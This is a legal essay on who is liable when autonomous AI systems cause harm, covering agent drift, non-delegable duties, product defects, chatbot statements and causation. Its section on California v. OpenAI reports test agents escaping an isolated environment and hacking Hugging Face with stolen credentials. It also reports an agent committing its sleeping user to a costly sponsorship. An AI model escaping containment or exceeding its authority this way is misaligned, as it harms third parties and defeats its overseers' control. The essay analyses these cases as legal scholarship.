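### Agents that depart from their task

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, borrows several rules about people who work for others. Yao sorts interactions between people and AI systems into three types. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent finds the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goal or direction without checking with anyone.

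When a person sets only the goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. In one of the paper's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Yao thinks Heyneman should not automatically be liable for that agreement, because he did not control how the agent did the task. The developer may be liable instead if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

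An agent that gives advice is more like a specialist consultant, whose advice professionals have to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, without checking them. Under Yao's approach, a developer could still share the blame in such a case if its product presented invented decisions as real and gave no warning.

Yao applies to autonomous drift the rule for employees who depart from their task, which American lawyers call frolic and detour. A van driver who goes a few streets out of his way for coffee is on a detour, and his employer still has to pay if he carelessly hits somebody. If he abandons his round and drives to the coast for the day, he is on a frolic, and the employer does not have to pay. Yao says an agent that has drifted is on a "computational frolic", so the user is not responsible and the developer is strictly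 liable for designing a system that could drift.

Only the first half of that conclusion comes from the rule about employees. When a van driver goes on a frolic, the law does not shift liability to whoever trained him. Yao gets the developer's liability from product law, which would apply equally without the analogy. The paper's main example of drift is based on *Garcia* and a similar case, in which the chatbots' users were the people harmed. Nobody was trying to hold those users liable, so freeing them from liability would have changed nothing. The developer's liability might also be less strict than it sounds, given the hurdle that Herbosch found in American design defect claims.

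Yao would have courts distinguish drift from a bad choice of means by checking the agent's logs for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the goal the person set. The delivery robot's logs show such a chain, since it took the road to deliver the parcel sooner. Yao's rules would therefore treat the robot like an independent contractor. The courier firm would be liable for the robot's choice of route only if the firm had controlled or knowingly approved that choice, though it could still be liable for its own carelessness.

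The employee comparison gives the opposite result for the same shortcut. A human courier who took it would have been on a detour at most, and the firm would have to pay if he was careless. Yao prefers the contractor comparison because the user chose the goal and the agent chose the means. That describes Heyneman, who was asleep, but it less clearly describes a courier firm that decided which robot to buy, where to send it and how quickly it had to deliver. Yao acknowledges that the framework has not yet been tested against court decisions.

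The most useful part of Yao's proposal is that agents should ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, expensive or legally significant, or that affects outsiders. A judge could treat the lack of such a check as carelessness or a design defect without deciding what kind of worker the agent resembles. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports a similar expectation from the UKJT, that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. Human contractors are a poor guide to developers' liability, because a contractor's independence makes the contractor liable.

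### Knives

The UKJT's comparison between general-purpose AI and knives concerns deliberate misuse. English law seldom holds one person liable for another's deliberate wrong, but it may do so if the first person created a source of danger. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks this could cover a developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could use it to cause certain kinds of harm. The UKJT expects such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems, because their developers know about possible misuse only in the general way that knife manufacturers do.

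A&O Shearman object that the misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. Scale does matter in negligence, because a reasonable person takes more care when the possible harm is greater. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker with one good eye, since an accident could blind him completely.

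However, scale can also help the developer. A&O Shearman also point out that judges are reluctant to find a duty of care to an indefinite number of strangers. If a model could harm almost anybody, a court might decide that its developer owed no duty to any of them. The difference in scale weakens the comparison with knives, but a claimant who relied on it could still lose.

Control is a more promising difference. A manufacturer that has sold a knife cannot see who is holding it or take it back. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can look for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. The UKJT treats continuing control as important elsewhere, suggesting that an application developer who sends out updates to deal with risks is more likely to owe a duty of care. It cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers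 who maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners who said thieves had taken their coins. The knife comparison works better for a model that anyone can download, because its developer has given up most of this control.

A claimant could instead cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a company involved in selling a ship for scrap owed a duty of care for creating a source of danger. The company knew that the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking methods were dangerous. A developer would rather be compared to the knife manufacturer, and a judge would have to decide which comparison is closer by asking how much the developer knew. If it was only generally aware that criminals exist, it would be closer to the knife manufacturer. It would look more like the ship seller if its own tests had shown that the model would help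 with a particular crime and it released the model without fixing this.

The knife comparison also works only if somebody misused the system. If an AI agent with a lawful task injures a person through its own choice of method, there is no criminal for the developer to blame, so the usual reason for not suing the knife manufacturer does not apply.

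## Which person answers for what an autonomous system does

The third premise of the existing-law argument is that every autonomous system has a person or company who can answer for it. Somebody always builds the system and somebody switches it on, so a claimant can always find someone to sue. To win, though, she needs a defendant who owed her a duty and broke it, or one who has to pay even without being at fault. Lawyers call the lack of any such defendant a liability gap.

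The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it rigorously, followed every applicable standard and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. Nobody can find out why it injured the child. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child stopped making a mess. If every company involved took all reasonable precautions, none of them was negligent. The family could still claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, since a robot is plainly goods, but they would have to show that it was defective, not merely that it hurt somebody.

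The Law Commission thinks that liability gaps may appear but are not inevitable, and that highly autonomous systems are most likely to produce them. It also points out that plenty of harm already goes uncompensated. For example, if a careful driver hits a child who runs out in front of the car, nobody has to pay. A liability gap is therefore an objection to existing law only if there is a good reason to make somebody pay for the harm.

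### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns, because nobody wrote the rules it ends up following. He thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they cannot control, so society would have to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

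The law can avoid part of this problem because it does not always need somebody to blame. The Adelaide shopkeeper who sold Dr Grant his underpants had done nothing wrong and still had to pay. However, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) defines a gap as a case in which the law does not hold responsible the people we think it should. On that definition, a gap can exist even when the victim receives full compensation, if the money comes from the wrong person.

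The usual reply to Matthias is that somebody always chose to deploy the system, and people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot control how it turns out. Herbosch makes this argument in legal terms, saying that relying on an AI agent is taking a risk and that courts have long experience of deciding whether a risk was reasonable. A deployer chooses the agent, decides how closely to supervise it and can stop using it at any time. A court can ask whether a careful firm would have made the same decisions.

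This reply shows that a court will always have human conduct to examine, but the court may find no fault with it. For example, a judge could review every decision the household robot's makers made and approve of them all.

### Contracts

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between the companies in a supply chain, and sees no special difficulty in applying contract law to AI. The companies can agree what the system must do, who pays if it fails and how much. (The Legal Statement leaves out how AI agents form contracts, as Whittaker notes, so it does not say whether Sebastian Heyneman had to honour the sponsorship that his agent agreed to in Davos.)

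These agreements can leave the loss with a company that was not at fault. A&O Shearman describe application developers as the "squeezed middle". Suppose the company that supplies a foundation model limits its liability to £10,000. An application developer builds the robot's driving software on that model, and the courier firm, as a large customer, insists that the developer cover any claim in full. If the cyclist's injuries cost £500,000 and the fault lay in the foundation model, the developer loses £490,000, even though it may not have been able to inspect the model.

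The cyclist is not a party to any of these contracts, so they do not limit what she can claim, but they affect whether the company she sues can afford to pay. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability, among other obstacles, distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause and make victims less likely to recover anything.

### Replacing an employee with a machine

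An employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's careless driving at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised him well. The UKJT thinks that this rule cannot apply to a robot because, as Mishcon de Reya explain, a robot has no liability of its own for the employer to share. The employer would still have to pay for harm caused by an employee who misused the robot, such as a dispatcher who sent it out after being told that its brakes were faulty.

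Suppose a human courier looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. His employer pays because the law treats the courier's mistake as a wrong. A robot's mistake is not a legal wrong, so if a robot makes an equally bad misjudgement, the firm pays only if the firm or one of its staff was careless. A firm that replaces its couriers with robots could therefore pay for fewer accidents even if its vehicles hit just as many people. This is a more serious problem for the third premise than Matthias's argument, because it does not depend on any theory of blame.

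American courts might be more flexible. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that they could plausibly extend employers' liability for their employees' acts to cover AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users. If a self-driving car caused a crash, a judge taking this approach could test whether it drove badly enough for someone to be liable by asking whether the same driving would have been careless in a human. That test would work for a car that ran a red light, but less well for one that braked because it mistook a shadow for a wall, which no human driver would do.

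English claimants are left having to prove that the deployer itself was negligent. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT says that companies without a contract with the victim will generally not be liable unless they were at fault. Pinsent Masons also quote its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whittaker reports this remark as part of the UKJT's discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the system's independence breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. Without that context, the remark would suggest something close to liability without fault.

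The UKJT's examples of carelessness by professionals include failing to investigate a new or untested system before using it, using one without understanding it well enough, and failing to oversee its outputs. Oversight is harder to demand of a courier firm, because a robot that needs somebody to watch it all day saves no labour. Herbosch adds that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that those who get too many warnings start to ignore them. He would relax the standard of care slightly for people in that position. Where nobody can usefully supervise a system, he thinks courts should concentrate on the decision to use it and keep using it. The cyclist's lawyers would therefore look for earlier incidents that would have led a careful firm to take the robot off the street.

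### Duties that a company cannot hand on

An autonomous system can cause harm even when its deployer has acted reasonably. The Law Commission describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor adapts another company's foundation model, using data that a specialist firm helped to prepare. If the system misdiagnoses a patient, the provider may have acted reasonably. The specialist firm may have had more influence over the mistake than the provider did, but it is so remote from the patient that it may not have owed her a duty.

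English law has a partial solution in non-delegable duties. Someone who owes such a duty can give the work to somebody else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would have to pay if the contractor's staff had been careless.

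The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of non-delegable duties after its consultation. It concluded that an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run most English hospitals, still owes its patients such a duty when it uses an AI diagnostic tool, and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). According to Mishcon de Reya, this applies even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

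The trust can then try to recover the money from the developer. A&O Shearman mention a 1978 statute that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another, so the developer must also have been liable to the patient. If the developer owed her no duty, the trust will need a promise of reimbursement in its contract, and Clyde & Co advise trusts to obtain a robust one.

The solution is only partial because the council's duty in *Woodland* was to make sure that somebody took care. If everyone at the pool had been careful, the girl would have lost her case. An AI tool can fail even though everybody involved was careful, and a court would have to decide whether a faulty tool is enough for liability when no human was careless.

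According to Deka Chambers, the UKJT's list of non-delegable duties also includes one covering operations on the highway that create dangers to people using it. This duty might help the cyclist. In *Holliday v National Telephone Co* (1899), a company laying telephone wires in a street hired a plumber, whose lamp exploded and splashed a passer-by with molten solder. The company had to pay, although the plumber was an independent contractor.

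The courier firm would cite *Phillips v Britannia Hygienic Laundry Co* (1923) in reply. A laundry's lorry broke an axle and damaged another vehicle, but the laundry was not negligent because it had paid competent mechanics to repair the lorry. A robot with a fault in its driving model seems closer to a lorry with a bad axle than to workmen soldering wires in the street. If a judge agreed, the cyclist would again have to prove that the firm itself was careless.

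### Developers of general-purpose models

The more uses a model has, the less likely its developer is to owe a duty to the person it harms. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. But the UKJT thinks the developer of a foundation model that thousands of businesses adapt is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because it is hard to show that the developer could have foreseen any particular one.

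This is reasonable with respect to knowledge, since a company that sells scan-reading software should know about scans. But a foundation model's developer may be the only company able to correct a flaw in the model, and that flaw can affect every product built on it. The UKJT's approach therefore tends to put liability on the application developer and the deployer, who know more about the use but have less control over the model.

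Similarly, when somebody deliberately misuses a model, the UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse, according to Pinsent Masons. This part of the Legal Statement contains the comparison with knives and the rare possibility of liability for creating a source of danger.

American negligence law may be no stricter. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing on a model, but someone then bypasses its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. It concludes that OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

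That conclusion gives too much weight to what other companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the crews of two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and they lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but a federal appeals court found the tugs' owner at fault. Judge Learned Hand explained that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A judge could say the same of AI companies. The claimant would still have to identify the missing precaution and show that it would have stopped the scam.

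### What counts as a defect

In the United States, a claimant can also sue the developer under product liability law if the court treats the software as a product. The case can then depend on whether the defect is in manufacturing or design. If one robot leaves the factory with a cracked camera, that is a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the design includes no sensor on the robot's left side, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

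An autonomous vehicle can injure somebody without being defective, and defects in AI systems are difficult to prove. Herbosch notes that a crash victim would need to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for her kind of crash, out of a vast number of possible ones. RAILS's *Product Liability in the Age of AI* similarly points out that it is hard to know whether different training data would have made the system safer, and harder still to know whether the improvement would have been worth the cost.

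A product can also be defective because the manufacturer did not warn of its dangers. An adequate warning may therefore protect the developer, and Herbosch points out that the warning need not reach the person who gets hurt. If the developer told the courier firm that the robot sometimes leaves the pavement, the developer could rely on that warning when sued by a cyclist who never saw it.

Herbosch's proposal to treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the training process, the data is part of the design. But if the product is only the finished model, meaning the numbers and operations that turn an input into an output, then the data is something the developer used to manufacture it, and bad data would resemble the sulphites left in Dr Grant's underpants.

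The proposal works best for mistakes in the data. Suppose the developer paid a contractor to label photographs, and the contractor labelled thousands of cyclists as road signs. The finished model departs from what the developer intended, much as a bottle with a snail in it departs from what its manufacturer intended. But if the labels were correct and the developer collected too few photographs of cyclists at night, the fault looks like one of design, because the developer got the data it asked for. Herbosch accepts that no established case law supports his classification and that models also go wrong for reasons other than bad data.

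The distinction is unnecessary in English law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, whatever made it unsafe. But the Act probably does not cover software supplied on its own.

### Blaming the chatbot

A company might also argue that the system, rather than the company, was responsible. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

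Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

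The UKJT would probably reach the same result. A&O Shearman report its view that a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear notice that the answers are AI-generated, and that nobody reviews them, could change this. (Deceit raises a separate problem, because it depends on what a human knew.)

*Moffatt* is good evidence that a tribunal can apply old law to a chatbot without difficulty, but it was an easy case. One company ran the website, the customer had a screenshot, and everybody agreed that the answer was wrong. The tribunal did not need to find out how the chatbot worked. It inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and Air Canada's failure to show what it had done to prevent one. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

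California has turned the same idea into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and blame other people or companies.

AB 316 therefore does not help a claimant who cannot prove that anyone was at fault. In the delivery robot case, it would stop the courier firm from arguing that the robot alone was to blame. The firm could still argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the accident, and on those facts it would win. A defender of existing law could fairly call the Bill a targeted adjustment, or say that it only confirms what a court would have decided anyway.

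### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI has acknowledged this and said that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

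Bonta makes further allegations that no court has tested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint puts about 1,200 agents on a message board and about 700 in what followed. OpenAI allegedly removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

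Bonta relies on two general laws that do not mention AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading. The public nuisance law, part of a code from 1872, covers things that damage health or interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, if they affect a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are foul smoke and blocked roads.

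To win on nuisance, Bonta will need to persuade a court that a way of testing software belongs on this list. One helpful precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeal court found three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home use knowing it was dangerous. The complaint's emphasis on what OpenAI knew fits that case well. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance to the marketing of opioid painkillers and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

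The complaint concentrates on OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and does not try to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta says this decision made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also states that the models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible, because someone who keeps a tiger in a weak cage can foresee that it may get out without being able to predict when. Bonta in effect gave the standard reply to Matthias when he told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

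OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that he also listed steps OpenAI has taken since the attack, including stronger safeguards and detailed public reports. As a legal defence, the point about other labs could backfire, because while it suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, it also suggests that everybody in the industry knew about the danger. OpenAI will have better arguments on the facts, such as how good its test environment was and what its staff could have noticed. The complaint remains the main court document, since California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond to a complaint after receiving it.

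Finding a defendant was easy here because OpenAI built the models, ran them and chose the test environment. In the delivery robot case, the courier firm and the developer can each blame the other. Bonta also has powers that an injured cyclist lacks, including subpoena power. Even so, he alleges that OpenAI refused to give full details of the incidents and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily edited messages.

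A victory for California would not necessarily compensate everybody the agents harmed. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state wants an order against unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far larger if she counted a violation for each customer OpenAI misled, as California's highest court did in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the money.

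### Making somebody pay without fault

Strict liability would let the family in the household robot example get compensation without having to find a careless company. It would also stop firms from reducing their liability by replacing employees with machines. Herbosch supports it because a developer that pays for all the harm its agents cause has an incentive to improve them, explain their limits and make their decisions easier to understand. He makes an exception where a well-informed deployer freely accepted the risk. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its weaknesses should bear the loss herself.

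Courts already have some strict liability rules that they could extend. American law imposes strict liability for unusual activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, as *Insuring emerging risks* explains. A company that tests agents capable of hacking other companies might be liable under this rule, but one that delivers parcels by pavement robot probably would not. England has the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. An agent that escapes from a test environment could be compared to that water. However, later judges confined the rule to dangerous things that escape from land and ruled out claims for personal injury. A judge who wanted to apply it to AI would have to reverse much of that case law.

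A serious objection to strict liability is that it can discourage safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars cause half as many accidents as human drivers, but their developers must pay for every accident, while human drivers pay only when they are careless. Developers would pass the cost on to customers, and some people would keep driving themselves instead. This is why Herbosch would use compulsory insurance for systems that benefit the wider public. Strict liability also doesn't settle which of several companies should pay, and it doesn't compensate victims if the liable company has no money.

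Britain has dealt with both problems for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has an obvious defendant who can pay, and the companies can argue about the cause among themselves. The think tank interface describes how the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the car from criminal liability for how it drives, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. A court could not have created the insurance scheme, because judges cannot make people buy insurance. The 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves, so it would not help somebody hit by an ordinary pavement robot.

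### Making the system a legal person

A more radical remedy would be to give AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the system itself. Vicarious liability could then apply too, because if a robot could commit a legal wrong, the courier firm could be liable for it as it would be for an employee's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the Commission did not take it up.

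Alexander and colleagues think the debate confuses two kinds of legal person. A company is a person because the law makes it one, while a human is a person because of what humans are, and the law only recognises this. American cases with names like *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* let a court decide who owns goods when the owner is absent or unknown. Sceptics sometimes reply that such cases show the law already treats objects as persons, but nobody thought the casks were responsible for anything.

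They argue for granting legal personality to some future systems, not present ones. They expect the law to become incoherent if it keeps treating very humanlike machines as objects while people try to marry them or leave them money. They accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases without change. The Law Commission likewise says that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify personality, but thinks rapid development is a reason to consider discussing it now.

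Legal personality for AI systems would not by itself compensate today's victims, because an AI system owns nothing and a judgment against it is worthless unless somebody gives it money or insurance. A law that required this could just as well require the developer or deployer to be insured. Without such a requirement, companies could avoid liability by shifting it to systems with no assets. They can already do something similar by setting up a subsidiary that owns one robot and very little else, and a second way to do it would leave the cyclist worse off.

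It is also unclear what would count as the person. A company has a registered name, an address and directors. About 1,200 agents, all running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature could treat each agent, each model or the whole group as a person. Under any of these options, Hugging Face would still want to sue OpenAI, because OpenAI has the money to pay damages.

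## Proving that someone's fault caused the harm

Suppose the cyclist in the delivery robot case proves that the courier firm was careless to send out its robot with so little testing. She still has to prove that this carelessness caused her injury. The fourth premise of the existing-law argument is that courts already know how to deal with hidden causes. Courts do have a lot of experience with them, but the claimant usually loses when nobody can find the cause.

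### The but-for test

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), three night watchmen went to a casualty department after drinking tea laced with arsenic. The doctor on duty sent them home without examining them, and one of them died a few hours later. The hospital had been careless, but the man's widow lost her case because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment.

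The cyclist has to show that longer trials would probably have revealed that the robot sometimes leaves the pavement, and that a careful firm would then have fixed the fault or kept the robot off the street. If she sues the developer for failing to warn the courier firm, she has to show that the firm would have acted on a warning. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co* (1962), a steel erector fell to his death while wearing no safety belt. His employer should have provided belts, but his widow lost her claim because he would almost certainly not have worn one.

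Nobody can say why the driving model took the road, so the cyclist may have to rely on accident rates. Suppose a properly tested robot has 2 accidents in every 10,000 trips and the firm's careless testing raises the rate to 5. Three of every five accidents would not have happened with proper testing, so there is a 60 per cent chance that carelessness caused hers. Because that is more likely than not, she recovers her whole loss.

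If careless testing raises the rate only to 3, the chance is 1/3 and she gets nothing. In general:

chance that carelessness caused the accident = (careless rate − careful rate) / careless rate

The probability that carelessness caused the harm is more than one half when harm occurs more than twice as often with carelessness as with care. English judges call this the "doubles the risk" test.

The first assumption behind the calculation is that the rates are reliable. If each rate came from only 10,000 trips, five accidents against two would be weak evidence. Even if both versions of the robot were equally safe, the careless version would have at least five of the seven accidents more than a fifth of the time.

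The cyclist's accident must also be typical of those in the figures. Her chance is much higher than 60 per cent if the extra three accidents all happened when robots left the pavement, which tested robots hardly ever do, and much lower if they all happened when robots failed to stop at junctions.

The third assumption, that careful testing removes three accidents and leaves the other two as they were, is a particular problem with machine learning, because retraining a driving model can change how it behaves on every trip. The better robot might still have two accidents in 10,000 trips, but on other streets and with other victims. All five people whom the careless firm's robots hit would then have escaped, and every case would meet the but-for test.

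A court would probably not let the cyclist win on that ground alone. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree blew down onto a speeding tram. The tram would not have been under the tree if the driver had kept to the speed limit, but Pennsylvania's highest court treated this as a coincidence, because speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. The cyclist similarly needs to show that poor testing made accidents like hers more likely, and for that she again needs the rates.

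### Why judges distrust the numbers

The UK Supreme Court considered the doubling test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Mrs Costello had worked for 18 years at a factory where her employer wrongly exposed her to small amounts of asbestos dust. She died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The trial judge found that asbestos in ordinary air had given her a 24 in a million risk of the disease, and that the factory had raised this to 28.39 in a million. He dismissed the claim because the increase was only 18 per cent. The Supreme Court held that he had used the wrong test for this disease, and her estate won under a special rule.

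The judges also discussed whether the doubling test could decide other cases. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to using it where a disease or injury has alternative causes, provided the data are sound. But he thought a risk only just over double was a "tenuous basis" for finding the real cause. Lord Rodger had a more basic doubt, because English law ordinarily requires a claimant to prove what happened in her own case, and statistics show only what happened in most cases like it.

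Lord Phillips repeated an American judge's example that shows the difficulty. A town has three blue taxis and one yellow one, and a taxi of unknown colour knocks somebody down. The chance that it was blue seems to be 75 per cent, but few people would make the blue company pay on that evidence alone. Lord Phillips pointed out that the companies' accident records and how carefully they hired drivers would matter much more than the number of taxis.

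*Expert Evidence, “Naked Statistics” and Standards of Proof* defends the use of statistics, arguing that a judge only has to believe that causation is more likely than not, not that it definitely occurred. This seems right, since eyewitness testimony also only makes a fact more or less probable. But if a judge could find the blue taxi company liable just because it runs most of the taxis in town, it would have to pay for every unexplained taxi accident there, including those the yellow taxis caused.

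The cyclist's figures would be better than the taxi numbers, because they describe how this kind of robot behaves. She may also be able to run an experiment. A&O Shearman report that the UKJT suggested experts could use simulations to compare different inputs or guardrails. An expert could run the firm's driving model and a properly tested one through the same street scene a thousand times each. If the firm's model left the pavement in 400 runs and the tested one in 40, the formula would give a 90 per cent chance that the fault caused the harm. Such an experiment was impossible in Mrs Costello's case, because nobody could repeat her life without the factory. The cyclist's expert could run it only if somebody had kept the model and the robot's sensor data.

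### When courts relax the test

Sometimes several careless people together cause a harm that would still have happened without any one of them. English courts can then hold each liable for a "material contribution" to the damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one staffed only by humans and the other using an AI system. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they take the pollution above a threshold.

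If removing either plant's waste would have kept the river below the threshold, though, each plant already meets the but-for test. The exception is more useful when there are three plants and the waste from any two would have been enough. Without the exception, all three owners would escape liability, because each could correctly say that the harm would have happened without his waste.

According to Mishcon de Reya, courts have used this exception for industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. But Deka Chambers point out that it applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened without their combined acts. The exception does not help the cyclist if the robot might have left the pavement without anyone being at fault.

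In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), several employers had wrongly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and medical science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the mesothelioma. Every employer would have avoided liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords held instead that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, so that victims could recover full damages from any one liable employer.

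Deka Chambers quote the UKJT's view that AI's "black box" nature "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way", as the Lords did in *Fairchild*. But the *Fairchild* rule applies only if the claimant has proved all she possibly can and the rival cause worked in much the same way as the defendant's wrong. Lord Hoffmann said in *Barker* that the rule would not cover lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

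The cyclist could probably meet the condition about rival causes, since the choice is between a mistake due to poor testing and a similar mistake that a well-tested robot would also have made. The condition that causation be impossible to prove is harder to meet. If experts can rerun the driving model, she can prove more than an asbestos victim could. If the firm has deleted the model, the obstacle is lost evidence rather than the limits of science. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Brown warned claimants to expect little flexibility on causation outside mesothelioma cases. A&O Shearman add that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a company that loses money because of an AI agent would find it even harder to rely on *Fairchild*.

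A third approach would treat the lost chance of avoiding harm as a loss in its own right. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy injured his hip when he fell from a tree, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Even prompt treatment would have left a 75 per cent chance of permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages for the lost 25 per cent chance. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for that chance, because the fall had probably already done the damage.

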